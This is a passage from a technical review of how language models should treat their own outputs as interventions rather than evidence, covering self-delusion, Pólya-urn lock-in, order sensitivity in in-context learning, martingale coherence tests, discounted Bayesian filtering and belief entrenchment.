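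The correct calculation treats the pick as an intervention, written $do(a)$. An intervention is a value that the agent sets itself, so it carries no information about hidden causes that would have influenced an expert. The model picks box 1 with some probability $q$ that does not depend on where the prize is, and $q$ cancels:

$$P(\theta=1 \mid do(a=1)) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot q}{\tfrac12 \cdot q + \tfrac12 \cdot q} = \frac12 .$$

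Up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, the two rules for updating on an action and its result are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \;\propto\; P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta), \qquad P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \;\propto\; P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) .$$

The two rules differ only in the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that an expert who knew the task would have taken the action. This factor is correct if an expert chose the action, but the model should drop it if it chose the action itself. The result $o$ is evidence in both cases. Suppose the model opens box 1 and finds a frog. The rule on the right gives the correct answer, that the prize is in box 2. The rule on the left gives both boxes a weight of zero, because an expert would never open a box with a frog in it.

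Choosing between the rules requires knowing what caused what. If a host put the prize into whichever box the player opened, the records would look exactly the same, but the player's pick would determine where the prize is, and certainty would be justified. The model could not distinguish the two cases from more records of the same kind.

Coherence tests do not detect self-delusion either. The model becomes certain of box 1 half the time and of box 2 the other half, so its expected future belief equals its present belief of 1/2, as the belief martingale property requires. The error appears only when someone compares the predictions with the outcomes.

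### Sequences of actions and observations

Over many steps, the agent should choose its next action from

$$P(A_{t+1} \mid do(a_{1:t}),\, o_{1:t}),$$

where $a_{1:t}$ are its own past actions and $o_{1:t}$ the observations that followed. It updates its beliefs about the task after every observation and never after an action. An equivalent procedure is to draw a task at random from the current posterior and do what the expert would do for that task. Statisticians call this Thompson sampling, and under broad conditions the agent's behaviour converges to the expert's.

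Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10%. An agent knows all this, but not which arm is best. Suppose it pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely if arm 3 is not the best, so the odds of arm 3 against any other arm should fall to a third. But an agent that conditions on its own action also multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Overall the odds double, so the agent becomes more confident in arm 3 after losing with it.

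The paper shows three runs of 20 rounds for each method. The agent that conditions on its actions settles on a wrong arm in two runs, and in one of them it pulls the same wrong arm in 19 of the 20 rounds. The agent that treats its actions as interventions is mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar problem over 2,000 steps with many combinations of expert skill and feedback quality. The agent that treated its actions as interventions matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. The other agent matched the expert only for some combinations, with a sharp boundary between success and failure. Where it failed, it repeated its first random choice indefinitely and was right about one time in five.

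In the slot machine example, the agent's success depends on the quality of both the feedback and the expert. If the feedback misled the agent 5% of the time instead of 25%, a loss would be 19 times as likely on a wrong arm as on the best one. That outweighs the factor of 6, which is how much more likely the expert is to choose the best arm than any other given arm. A better expert makes the problem worse because it increases this factor, which would be 96 if the expert chose the best arm 96% of the time and each other arm 1%. Swamy and colleagues found that the agent succeeded over a wider range of feedback quality when the expert made more mistakes.

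The argument carries over to text. Suppose a user writes $x_1$, the model writes $x_2$ and the user writes $x_3$. Let $\theta$ be whatever the user knows and the model does not. The correct posterior is

$$P(\theta \mid x_1, do(x_2), x_3) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(x_1 \mid \theta)\,P(x_3 \mid \theta, x_1, x_2),$$

which leaves out $P(x_2 \mid \theta, x_1)$. The model's words still appear in the last factor because they help to interpret the user's reply: "No, it's tacos" makes sense only as an answer to something. So treating text as an intervention is different from deleting it.

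*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that lacks the information to identify a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". The people who wrote its training text usually knew the author when they named one, so a name in that text was good evidence. When the model treats its own guess as the same kind of evidence, it repeats the name with growing confidence.

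Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that conditioning and intervening give the same answer if nothing hidden influenced the expert or if the observations already reveal the task. The answers are nearly the same if the observations almost reveal it. A coding assistant that has the relevant source file in its context, for example, has little reason to rely on its earlier guess about a function's name. The risk of treating that guess as evidence is greatest when the assistant hasn't read the file and keeps writing without checking.

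### Factual and counterfactual training signals

The proposed remedy changes the training data. Each training episode starts with a random task, which the expert sees and the agent does not. When an observation arrives, the trainer computes a log loss on the agent's prediction of it, which is the factual signal. When the agent has to act, it assigns a probability to each action and samples one, and the episode continues from that action. The expert then gives the action it would have taken in the same situation, and the trainer computes the agent's log loss on that action. This is the counterfactual signal, because the expert's action is used only to compute the loss and is never carried out.

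The proof that this works relies on the agent choosing its own actions during training. It samples them without seeing $\theta$, so their probability is the same for every task consistent with what it has observed, and cancels from the posterior. The lowest log loss therefore comes from averaging the expert's answers with the weights that the intervention rule gives, and the agent needs no separate mechanism for interventions. In prize-or-frog, its training episodes include frogs half the time, so it learns to predict a prize with probability 1/2.

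The proof assumes a network flexible enough to represent the optimal solution. It also requires an expert who is available during training and can respond to situations the agent creates. Recordings of an expert are not enough, because if the agent picks box 2 where the recorded expert picked box 1, the recording does not show what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with box 2 may come from a round where the prize was elsewhere. Collecting more recordings does not solve this problem, and Ortega and colleagues leave learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

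In chat, the same word can come from the user or the model, and it should count differently as evidence in each case. The model must therefore distinguish 64 possible histories of three binary symbols instead of 8, because each symbol may be an observation (from the user) or an intervention (by the model).

### A coherent Bayesian fed its own samples

Even without an expert, a perfect Bayesian can reach a confident conclusion from its own samples. For the coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, it first gives heads a probability of 1/2. It then samples a toss from that prediction and adds the result to its data as if it were a real toss. Laplace's rule then raises the probability of heads to 2/3 if the sample was heads, or lowers it to 1/3 if it was tails, even though nobody has tossed the coin.

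Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one white ball and one black ball, and whenever someone draws a ball, they put it back with another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely on the next draw. After any number of draws, every possible count of white balls drawn is equally likely. If white stands for heads, then after 98 imaginary tosses about 61% of runs have a next-head probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. Uncertainty also shrinks within each run. After 69 heads in 98 tosses, the estimated chance of heads is 0.70, and its standard deviation has fallen from 0.29 at the start to about 0.05.

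Averaged across runs, though, the probability stays at 1/2. After one toss the mean is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac12$, and the same holds after any number of tosses. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, explain the general result, which Joseph Doob proved in 1949. Under mild conditions, the estimate in each run converges to a random value, and the spread of these values is the uncertainty that a user measures by simulating the rest of a drug trial. In an example with ten real observations and 1,000 generated ones, the runs settled on different values whose spread closely matched the original posterior. A single run is misleading because it gives a precise estimate based partly on invented data. Under the intervention rule, the imaginary tosses would leave beliefs about the real coin unchanged.

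Lock-in within a run is therefore compatible with Bayesian reasoning, but a systematic shift in the average over many runs is not. For example, a model that starts at 1/2 may be coherent even if each run ends near a different arbitrary value, but not if the runs end at 0.7 on average.

This test requires the model to sample from its own probabilities and, for predictions of the next item, it also requires exchangeability. Suppose the prior slightly favours heads and the model always outputs the most probable symbol (greedy decoding). It writes heads every time, and each one makes heads more probable, so the predicted probability of heads climbs towards 1 in every run even though every update is correct. The test also does not apply when an experimenter writes mistakes into the context, because the average prediction is conserved only over continuations that the model would have produced itself.

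### An assistant reading its own transcript

An earlier mistake in a transcript can mislead an assistant about the facts, as in the Maxwell example, and about how reliable its author is. In ordinary documents, a mistake suggests that the author is likely to make more.

Suppose 90% of authors are careful and make errors in 1% of steps, while the other 10% are careless and make errors in 20% of steps. Before reading anything, a Bayesian reader gives the next step a 2.9% chance of containing an error. After one error, the probability that the author is careless rises from 10% to 69%, and the chance of an error at the next step rises to 14%. This inference is sound when someone else wrote the document. But an assistant that samples its next step from the same prediction will make errors at the rate it predicts, and each new error will seem to confirm that the author is careless.

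Under this mechanism alone, the error rate averaged over all runs stays at 2.9% at every step. If the assistant makes no error at the first step, the expected rate falls slightly, to just under 2.6%. Errors are concentrated in some runs, and other runs have unusually few. If the average rises as transcripts get longer, something else must be the cause, such as harder steps, a model that assigns higher probability to errors later in a text, or a network that does not follow Bayes' rule.

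It is partly reasonable to infer from mistakes in the context that their author is careless, even when the author is the assistant. Someone who finds three mistakes in their own sums has learned something about their arithmetic and should check the rest. But an assistant that imitates a careless author makes more mistakes instead of checking its work more carefully.

Douglas and colleagues describe a related problem, in which an agent chooses as if someone less competent will make its later moves. In their card game, a player chooses diamonds or hearts in each of three rounds. Choosing diamonds all three times always wins, choosing hearts first wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with diamonds win, so two-thirds of all winners started with hearts. A model trained on these games and asked to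 play like a winner therefore starts with hearts two-thirds of the time. Yet if it started with diamonds, it would play two more diamonds and always win. By the same logic, an assistant that has inferred that the author is careless might avoid a good plan that needs several correct steps in a row.

A model that ignored its own text would lose a useful record of its computation, even though that text contains no new observation of the world. A network does only limited computation per token, so when it multiplies two long numbers it needs the intermediate results it has written. An ideal Bayesian would gain nothing from writing them down, because it has already worked out every consequence of its data.

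A model that relies on its reasoning in this way is also easy to redirect. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested this by adding one sentence to a model's unfinished reasoning about a move on a grid, without changing the grid. The sentence was written as if the model had looked at the grid again and found that its second-choice move was correct. In 201 cases, this was not the move the model would eventually have made. Among these, the model's preference switched to the suggested move every time when it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 95% or more.

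### Self-generated context and planning

Self-generated context can also help. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, give a Bayesian account of why a model's early plans often fail to predict its later output. For a prompt $I$ in some domain $\phi$, they describe the model's plan for the whole response $s$ as

$$P(s \mid I, \phi) \;\propto\; P(I \mid s, \phi)\,P(s \mid \phi).$$

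The first factor measures how well a planned response fits the prompt, and the second is the model's prior over responses in that domain. On this account, text written by people is slightly unfamiliar to a model, so at first the fit is uncertain and the prior dominates. As the model adds its own text, the context becomes more familiar and the plan moves towards what the prompt asked for. The account predicts that the early bias towards the prior shrinks and plans become more stable as the response goes on.

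In the first experiment, two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, guessed the heights of random British adults 60 times in a row. They did this from 69 starting values, and a regression then predicted later guesses from their internal activations. Predictions were much worse for guesses further ahead, but at a fixed distance of eight tokens they improved as the sequence grew, until the activations accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in Llama's guesses and close to all of it in Qwen's. This improvement fits the account, but the experiment used greedy decoding, which can make a model fall into repetitive patterns that would also be easy to predict.

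The second experiment has a known correct answer. Yan and colleagues gave the models 64 numbers drawn from a normal distribution and asked them to continue the list with 64 more. They then gave the models only the generated numbers and asked for another 64. They did this 100 times for each of seven true means between −50 and 50. The first continuations usually started too low and then moved towards the true mean. With a true mean of 10, the first number Llama generated averaged −1.9 after real samples and 9.4 after its own output.

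Self-generated context helped only in some cases. For Llama, it moved the first number significantly closer to the true mean for three of the seven means, but significantly further away when the true mean was 30 or −30. For Qwen, none of the seven differences was significant. The evidence for the early bias is stronger than the evidence that a model's own text removes it. Both experiments used lists of numbers, so the pattern may not hold for ordinary prose.

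The early bias is also a systematic shift. When an exchangeable Bayesian samples from its own predictions, the first and fiftieth numbers it generates have the same average over many runs. The models' averages differed, so the models were not behaving like exchangeable Bayesians. The paper's account is Bayesian in a looser sense, since it lets the interpretation of the prompt change as the context becomes more familiar.

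### Can models learn to discount their own outputs?

Ortega and colleagues wrote about models that learn by predicting other people's text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If a model opens a box at random and then bets heavily on finding a prize, it loses half its bets, and training should discourage such bets. So a model trained this way may learn to discount its own guesses as evidence without being given a formula for interventions.

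Theory supports this reply under some conditions. Douglas and colleagues show that retraining on the correct distribution of outcomes removes self-delusion in a simple setting with one hidden variable. Swamy and colleagues prove that an agent that practises in the environment can eventually match the expert on average, even if it can't ask the expert questions. Their proof assumes that the history eventually reveals what the expert knew and that the agent can recover from early mistakes. An agent that only imitates recordings has no such guarantee, and its early errors can compound.

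Douglas and colleagues also tested the idea on a padlock with 15 switches. The expert players knew the whole code, but a small transformer trained on their games could learn only the ten positions that never changed. It treated its own final moves as evidence that the lock was about to open. After further training on its own games, with the failures labelled, the gap between its predicted and actual chance of success, measured as relative entropy, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. It found the code 17% of the time, compared with 16% before, so the training improved its predictions much more than its play.

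Some current training methods closely resemble counterfactual teaching. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes part of an answer, and a copy of the model with extra information, such as a worked solution, supplies probabilities for the next token. The first model learns to match those probabilities. As in Ortega and colleagues' scheme, the learner produces the history and a better-informed teacher provides the advice.

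Such a teacher can still set a bad example. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of these methods, warns that a teacher who already knows the answer stops hesitating, and that a student who cannot reconstruct the missing information may learn a poor policy. The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* makes a similar point about imitating people. A person with more common sense than the model rarely needs to ask a common-sense question, so a model that copies this habit will guess when it should ask. In prize-or-frog, an expert would never pay to look inside a box before picking. A student of that expert could learn that its own pick is not evidence of what the box contains and still not learn to look. Rewarding the student for finding the prize could teach it to look, if it sometimes tries looking.

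To discount its own text, a model must be able to tell which text is its own. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that trained assistants can do this to some extent. They compared five models on answers to the same 20 prompts, and each model's predictions were more confident on its own answers than on any other model's. In one model family, the effect was essentially absent after pretraining on general text. It appeared after training on example conversations, but only for text in the assistant's part of the chat. Training on preferences between answers extended it to text outside that part, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check decides whether an output is rewarded, strengthened it further.

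But a model can recognise its own text without discounting it as evidence. Greater confidence after its own text is, if anything, the opposite of what discounting would predict, although a model can be sure of its next word without being sure that its earlier claims are true. Past errors also still affect performance. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured drops of 10–20% when failed attempts were in the context. Reinforcement learning probably reduces self-delusion where training often exposes it and penalises the result. The evidence on recognition may not apply to long agent transcripts, because Asvin G. and Lindsey used simple prompts and do not know how recognition behaves when a model's own text alternates with files and tool results.

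## Statistical tests of order invariance and coherent updating

Order invariance is the easiest Bayesian prediction to test. A researcher shuffles the demonstrations in a prompt, which leaves the task unchanged, and checks whether the answers change. In *Fantastically ordered prompts and where to find them* (2021), Lu and colleagues found that reordering the same examples could move a model's performance on text classification from near chance to near the best results then known.

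### Order sensitivity in recent models

Newer models show smaller swings, but still show them. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, including Gemma-3-27B and GPT-5-nano but not the largest commercial ones. For each dataset, they drew ten sets of demonstrations and put each set in ten random orders. Reordering a fixed set changed accuracy with an average standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points, which typically means a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders. Changing the set gave a standard deviation of 2.3 points. An exchangeable Bayesian's accuracy could vary with the choice of examples, since different examples carry different information, but not with their order. GPT-5-nano was more sensitive to the order of the examples (2.3 points) than to the choice of examples (2.0).

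Randomness in how a model samples its answers could explain some of this variation, but not all of it, because the order that did best on a separate development set also did almost as well as the best possible order on the test questions. The good orders were specific to a dataset, and one that worked well on one set of maths problems did no better than a random order on another.

Adding demonstrations can make their order matter more, even though it leaves less uncertainty about the task. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested up to 128 demonstrations. Order sensitivity stayed low on classification tasks, but on reasoning tasks, where each demonstration included a worked solution, it grew with the number of demonstrations for both Qwen2.5-14B and the thinking model Qwen3-14B. They used only five random orders per setting, and a standard deviation estimated from five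 values is typically off by about a third, but the trend reappeared with a second sample of demonstrations.

Chung and colleagues suggest that a model learns from worked solutions as a student learns from a course, so a good sequence of lessons helps. When they ordered the demonstrations so that the topic changed gradually, accuracy rose by up to 5.4 points on a maths task with 64 demonstrations. Their account would explain the order effect, but the effect would still not be Bayesian. Rearranging the problems in a textbook does not change what they are evidence for, so an ideal reasoner would learn the same from any order, and only a reader with limited computation needs the easy problems first.

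### Continuing a sequence with the model's own samples

Shuffling tests how a model treats data it is given, while Falck and colleagues tested what happens when the model also continues the data. In their drug-trial example, a company has results for 50 of 100 patients. It uses a language model to generate the remaining results many times, and continues the trial only if the new drug does well enough on average. If the generated patients shift the average prediction, the prediction for patient 51 depends on whether the model generates that patient first or last, and the company has no reason to prefer either answer. Falck and colleagues call a shift that the model causes by querying itself an "introspective hallucination".

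The experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The data came from three simple sources:

- coins with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads
- numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean
- patient records in which half the patients had a fever, and the disease was present in 70% of those with a fever and 30% of the others.

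The prompts told the models that the items were independent draws from one source. In the main coin experiment, each model saw 50 tosses and then generated either 25 or 100 more. This was repeated for 200 paths, and the main test statistic was

$$T = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{j=1}^{200}\big(\bar y^{(j)}_{\text{first half}} - \bar y^{(j)}_{\text{second half}}\big),$$

where $\bar y^{(j)}$ is the share of heads in one half of path $j$'s generated tosses. Under the predictive martingale property, its expected value is zero. A second statistic checked whether a toss was more closely related to its immediate neighbour than to a toss further away. To allow for chance, Falck and colleagues ran the same procedure 300 times with an exact Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over the coin's bias, and checked whether the model's statistics fell within the Bayesian's 95% interval.

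Most models stayed inside the interval when they generated 25 tosses, though GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Failures were more frequent with 100 generated tosses. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B kept drifting towards heads when they generated 1,000 tosses after seeing 100.

The short test is much less sensitive than the long one, so passing it is weak evidence of coherence. For a fair coin and 200 paths, the interval is about ±2.8 percentage points with 25 tosses and ±1.4 with 100. A steady drift also has four times as many tosses to build up between the two halves of the longer path. The 100-toss test can therefore detect a drift per toss about one-eighth as large.

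In the long test, a few lapses could look like a general failure of reasoning. If a model has a 1% chance of losing track of the task at each step, it will do so at least once in 22% of 25-toss paths and 63% of 100-toss paths. Falck and colleagues tried to limit this problem by removing paths with unusual averages. For a user who needs 100 simulated patients, however, these lapses are as harmful as failures with any other cause.

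The models failed more clearly on the other data. On normally distributed numbers with a true mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 failed even with short continuations. GPT-3.5 passed, but the numbers it generated had a variance of only 0.71. A Bayesian who knows that the variance is 1 must generate numbers with a variance above 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to it. On the patient records, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed.

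GPT-3.5 also had the wrong amount of uncertainty about the coin. Its simulated futures varied too little when it had seen few tosses, and their spread then shrank too slowly as it saw more. A strong prior close to the truth could explain the small early spread, but it would also keep the spread small later, and no ordinary prior accounts for both results.

These failures differ from the lock-in of a coherent Bayesian that treats its own samples as data, because lock-in leaves the average over many runs unchanged. The test works only if the model cannot tell its own samples from the given data, so Falck and colleagues pasted each of GPT-4's samples back into the user's part of the chat. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models that had been through instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests), generally did worst. This suggests that instruction tuning makes models less Bayesian, but two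 models are too few to establish it.

### Coherence without accuracy

*From Drift to Coherence* applies a similar test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answered the same question repeatedly, with each answer added to the context. On a commonsense question, Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the context began with five answers that the model had given independently, or when the model was fine-tuned to match its early predictions to its later ones. *Position* (2025) describes a similar pattern in prior-fitted networks, which were trained on simulated datasets to make Bayesian predictions. Their predictions became slightly too narrow over the first few self-generated samples and then stabilised.

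Falck's test can show that a model is incoherent on exchangeable data, but passing it does not show that the model's probabilities are right. For example, a model that samples its first answer from its own probabilities and repeats it forever satisfies the martingale property exactly. On one benchmark, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% when the answer came from its own unseeded sequence. Starting the sequence with five seed answers restored accuracy to 78%, but the average gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy rose from 13 to 20 percentage points.

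### What order dependence costs in log loss

Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Chlon and colleagues accept that the tests rule out an exact exchangeable Bayesian, but argue that what matters for prediction is how much the violations increase log loss. The answers a model would have given to orderings it was never shown do not affect its log loss.

Let $b$ be the Bayesian's prediction, which is the same for every order, and $q^g$ the model's prediction when the examples are in order $g$. Let $\bar q$ be the average of the model's predictions over all admissible orders. Then

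$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q^g) = \mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q) + J, \qquad J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim b}\big[\log \bar q(y) - \mathbb{E}_g \log q^g(y)\big] \ge 0 .$$

The left side is the expected one-step regret from using a single random order. It equals the regret of the order-averaged predictor plus $J$, the order-averaging gain. $J$ cannot be negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

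For example, suppose the Bayesian gives heads a probability of 0.7, while the model gives 0.6 in one order and 0.8 in the other. The average of the model's two probabilities is exactly right, so its regret is zero. The single orders have regrets of 0.031 and 0.041 bits, so $J$ is 0.036 bits. Although $J$ is small, the order would determine the decision of someone who acts only when the probability is above 0.7.

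The excess losses on coin tosses mentioned earlier, 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for Qwen2.5-14B, were measured on predictions made with a single order. For sequences with four possible symbols, also after 256 examples, the losses were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. The order-averaged predictors were much closer to the Bayesian on coins, at 0.0022 and 0.0010 bits, which suggests that about nine-tenths of the small excess came from using a single order. This share is approximate because the order-averaged figures measure relative entropy in the opposite direction, from the model to the Bayesian.

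Chlon and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far predictions can differ between orders for a given average regret. With two outcomes and an average regret of 0.020 bits, the root-mean-square difference can be at most about 17 percentage points. An average regret this low therefore rules out extreme order dependence, but not differences large enough to change a decision.

The result after 256 tosses also does little to show whether the model is Bayesian or merely counting, because with that much data the Bayesian prediction is almost the same as the observed frequency. The two differ when data are scarce, since simple counting gives zero probability to any symbol that has not appeared yet. With four examples of a four-symbol sequence, the order-averaged 7B model was closer to the Bayesian prediction than to simple counting by 0.76 bits. It was not consistently closer to the Bayesian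 prediction than to Laplace's rule, but that rule is also Bayesian, with a different prior.

On ordinary tasks, the benefit of averaging predictions over several orders instead of using one varied widely. Qwen2.5-7B answered 1,200 questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, with eight demonstrations in 16 orders. Averaging the predictions reduced loss by only 0.003 bits per question and did not significantly change accuracy. Of the 359 questions that the averaged predictor got wrong, the model got 319 wrong in all 16 orders, so choosing a better one of those orders could not have corrected them. When the shuffled items were retrieved passages of evidence, averaging reduced loss by 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.014 for Llama-3.1-8B.

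### Positional encoding as a cause

Transformers receive each token's position through a positional encoding. Chlon and colleagues tested whether this encoding causes the order effects by changing the position numbers given to Qwen2.5-7B, without changing its weights or the text. They restarted the numbering at each demonstration, so the numbers still indicated the order of tokens within a demonstration but no longer indicated the demonstration's place in the list.

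On coin prediction, this change cut the variance across orderings by a factor of 21, but log loss rose slightly, from 0.89 to 0.92 bits, perhaps because such numbering never appeared in training. So a model can become more order-invariant and predict worse. In a control task where the model needed position to identify the first demonstration as the relevant one, the same change raised the loss from 0.18 to 0.95 bits.

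This is good evidence that positional encoding accounts for much of the order effect in a real model. Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers on coin tosses, with four kinds of positional encoding and with none. They had designed these networks to ignore order when no encoding was present, so the variance across orderings was bound to be zero, and it was, to within rounding error. With encoding, it was between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$. This shows that encoding can introduce order effects in such networks. It doesn't establish Chlon and colleagues' broader conclusion that failures of exchangeability come from the encoding and not from the architecture, because most language models let each token draw only on earlier tokens, which can make order matter even without positional encoding. The effects in the small networks were also tiny, since a variance of $10^{-6}$ is a standard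 deviation of a tenth of a percentage point.

### What log loss on given data leaves out

The reply by Chlon and colleagues applies to data that come from outside the model. In their coin experiments, the model predicts the next toss and then sees a real one, which doesn't depend on the prediction. In Falck's experiments, the model's prediction determines the next toss, so an error becomes part of the data and affects later predictions.

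A small excess loss on given data can become a large drift when a predictor generates its own data. Suppose a predictor follows Laplace's rule but always adds 8.3 percentage points to the probability of heads. On a fair coin with plenty of data, this raises its log loss by only 0.020 bits per toss. If it sees 50 real tosses, half of them heads, and then samples further tosses from its own predictions, its first prediction is 0.58. Its average prediction rises to 0.67 after 100 of its own tosses and to 0.83 after 1,000. With real tosses, it would have stayed at about 0.58. The excess measured in Qwen may not be a constant bias of this kind, but the log-loss figure alone does not rule one out.

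Averaging over orders does not solve this problem either. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* averages over orders to bring a model closer to exchangeability, but treats stability under self-generated data as a separate condition. The method adds extra questions to the context and keeps only those whose answers leave the original prediction nearly unchanged on average. This filter works for choosing test questions, but an agent cannot discard every step of its work that shifts its later predictions.

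The two results are compatible because models can be close to Bayesian in average log loss when they predict given sequences and still drift when they continue those sequences themselves. The first result is more relevant to an agent that mostly reads tool results, and the second to one that writes for a long time without checking anything.

### Discounting old evidence

Both sets of coin experiments assume that the source stays the same. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) tested what models do when it changes. Each sequence had 100 observations. In one task, a loaded die switched its favoured face at observation 51; in the other, the mean of a normal distribution moved from 2 to −2. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B.

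Zhang and colleagues compared the models' predictions with a Bayesian who partly forgets. Before each update, this Bayesian raises the old posterior to a power $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$p_t(\theta) \;\propto\; p(y_t \mid \theta)\; p_{t-1}(\theta)^{\gamma} .$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is Bayes' rule. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an observation that is $k$ steps old counts $0.9^k$ as much as a new one, so the total weight of all past data never exceeds that of ten new observations. The best-fitting $\gamma$ was below 1 for every model, and lower for the instruction-tuned versions. The models stayed close to their best-fitting filters. The difference between model and filter typically accounted for less than 13% of the total error, and most of the rest came from the difference between the filter and the truth.

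Forgetting helps after the source changes. If we ignore noise and the prior, a Bayesian who assumes a constant source would estimate the mean at 1.33 after 50 observations at 2 followed by ten at −2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimate would be −0.61. If the source never changes, forgetting discards useful data. The estimate's standard error would level off at about 0.23, while with $\gamma = 1$ it would fall to 0.10 after 100 observations and keep falling.

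*Sufficiency Theorem and Closed-Form Posterior for a Windowed Change Point Detection Task* (2026) describes when an ideal observer should give old evidence less weight. In a changing environment, the observer discounts each piece of evidence by the probability that the environment has changed since. An observer who must respond to a change within a fixed time can also discard older evidence, because only recent evidence bears on the decision. So an assistant should give an old request less weight once the user has asked for something else. But the first patients in a drug trial should count as much as the last, and a rule such as "never delete this directory" should not lose weight because the user stated it many steps ago.

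The experiment does not establish which kind of forgetting the models have. Every sequence contained a change, and a forgetting filter will fit any predictor that adapts to the change better than a filter that never forgets. This includes a Bayesian who allows for a possible change, like the observer of the coin-swapping dealer. To support their claim that the discounting is intrinsic to the models, Zhang and colleagues would need sequences without a change, or with changes at different rates. An ideal observer would adjust the discount to each sequence, whereas an intrinsic discount would stay the same. *Forgetting as a Feature* (2026) uses the same kind of discount factor and presents it as similar to human memory, but that similarity does not make the discount right for a given task.

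*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) proposes a test to separate forgetting from justified change. A learner updates on outcomes drawn from its own predictions. If its predictions stay the same on average across those outcomes, it has not forgotten anything, even if a single surprising outcome changes them.

A forgetting filter can fail this kind of test, which connects the discounting result to Falck's experiments. For example, after a long series of coin tosses with 70% heads, a filter with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a uniform prior predicts heads with probability 0.67. If it then continues with its own samples, the real tosses fade and the prior pulls the average prediction towards 1/2, to 0.61 after 25 samples and 0.53 after 100. Discounting would therefore cause more drift in longer continuations, which is what Falck and colleagues observed. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-2-7B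 and Mistral-7B drifted towards heads rather than 1/2.

### Predictable changes of opinion

The belief martingale property does not need exchangeability, so researchers can also test it on open-ended questions. He and colleagues had models reason about whether a claim was true and measured how their beliefs changed along the way. Across many questions, they fitted the regression

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \varepsilon ,$$

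where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the belief before a reasoning step, $\Delta b$ is the change and $\varepsilon$ is the error term. The Martingale Score is the estimated $\beta_1$. If beliefs cannot predict their own changes, it should be close to zero. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

The questions came from forecasting sites, the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView (where people invite arguments against their opinions), and a machine learning conference's decisions on whether to accept papers. The six models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself, under one of three system prompts.

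With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 scores were positive. Scores averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. At a score of 0.1, a belief of 0.7 rises by 0.02 more per step than a belief of 0.5. If the score stayed at 0.1 for ten steps, the gap between them would grow from 0.20 to 0.52. Telling the model to think critically barely lowered the overall average, from 0.075 to 0.072. Debate worked better on forecasting, where none of its 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

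On forecasting questions, set-ups with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so always answering 50% gives 0.25. With step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score just under 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to a Brier score above 0.25. The link remained when He and colleagues controlled for the model, the prompt and the type of reasoning. They did not establish a link for paper decisions, which they attribute to noise in the decisions.

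A positive score could also come from a model that isn't entrenched but whose first impressions are right and too cautious. Such a model would become more accurate as it moved further in the direction it started. The link between positive scores and worse forecasts counts against this explanation for forecasting, but r/ChangeMyView has no correct answers, so the same check isn't possible there.

The way belief is measured is a more serious weakness. The belief ratings come from GPT-4o, which is prompted to give its own belief after each step, not the belief that the reasoning expresses. It also receives all the steps at once. If later steps influence its rating of the first, that rating already reflects part of the later change in belief, which would produce a positive score even for a perfectly coherent reasoner. Random errors in the first rating would lower the score, because a rating that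 is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one.

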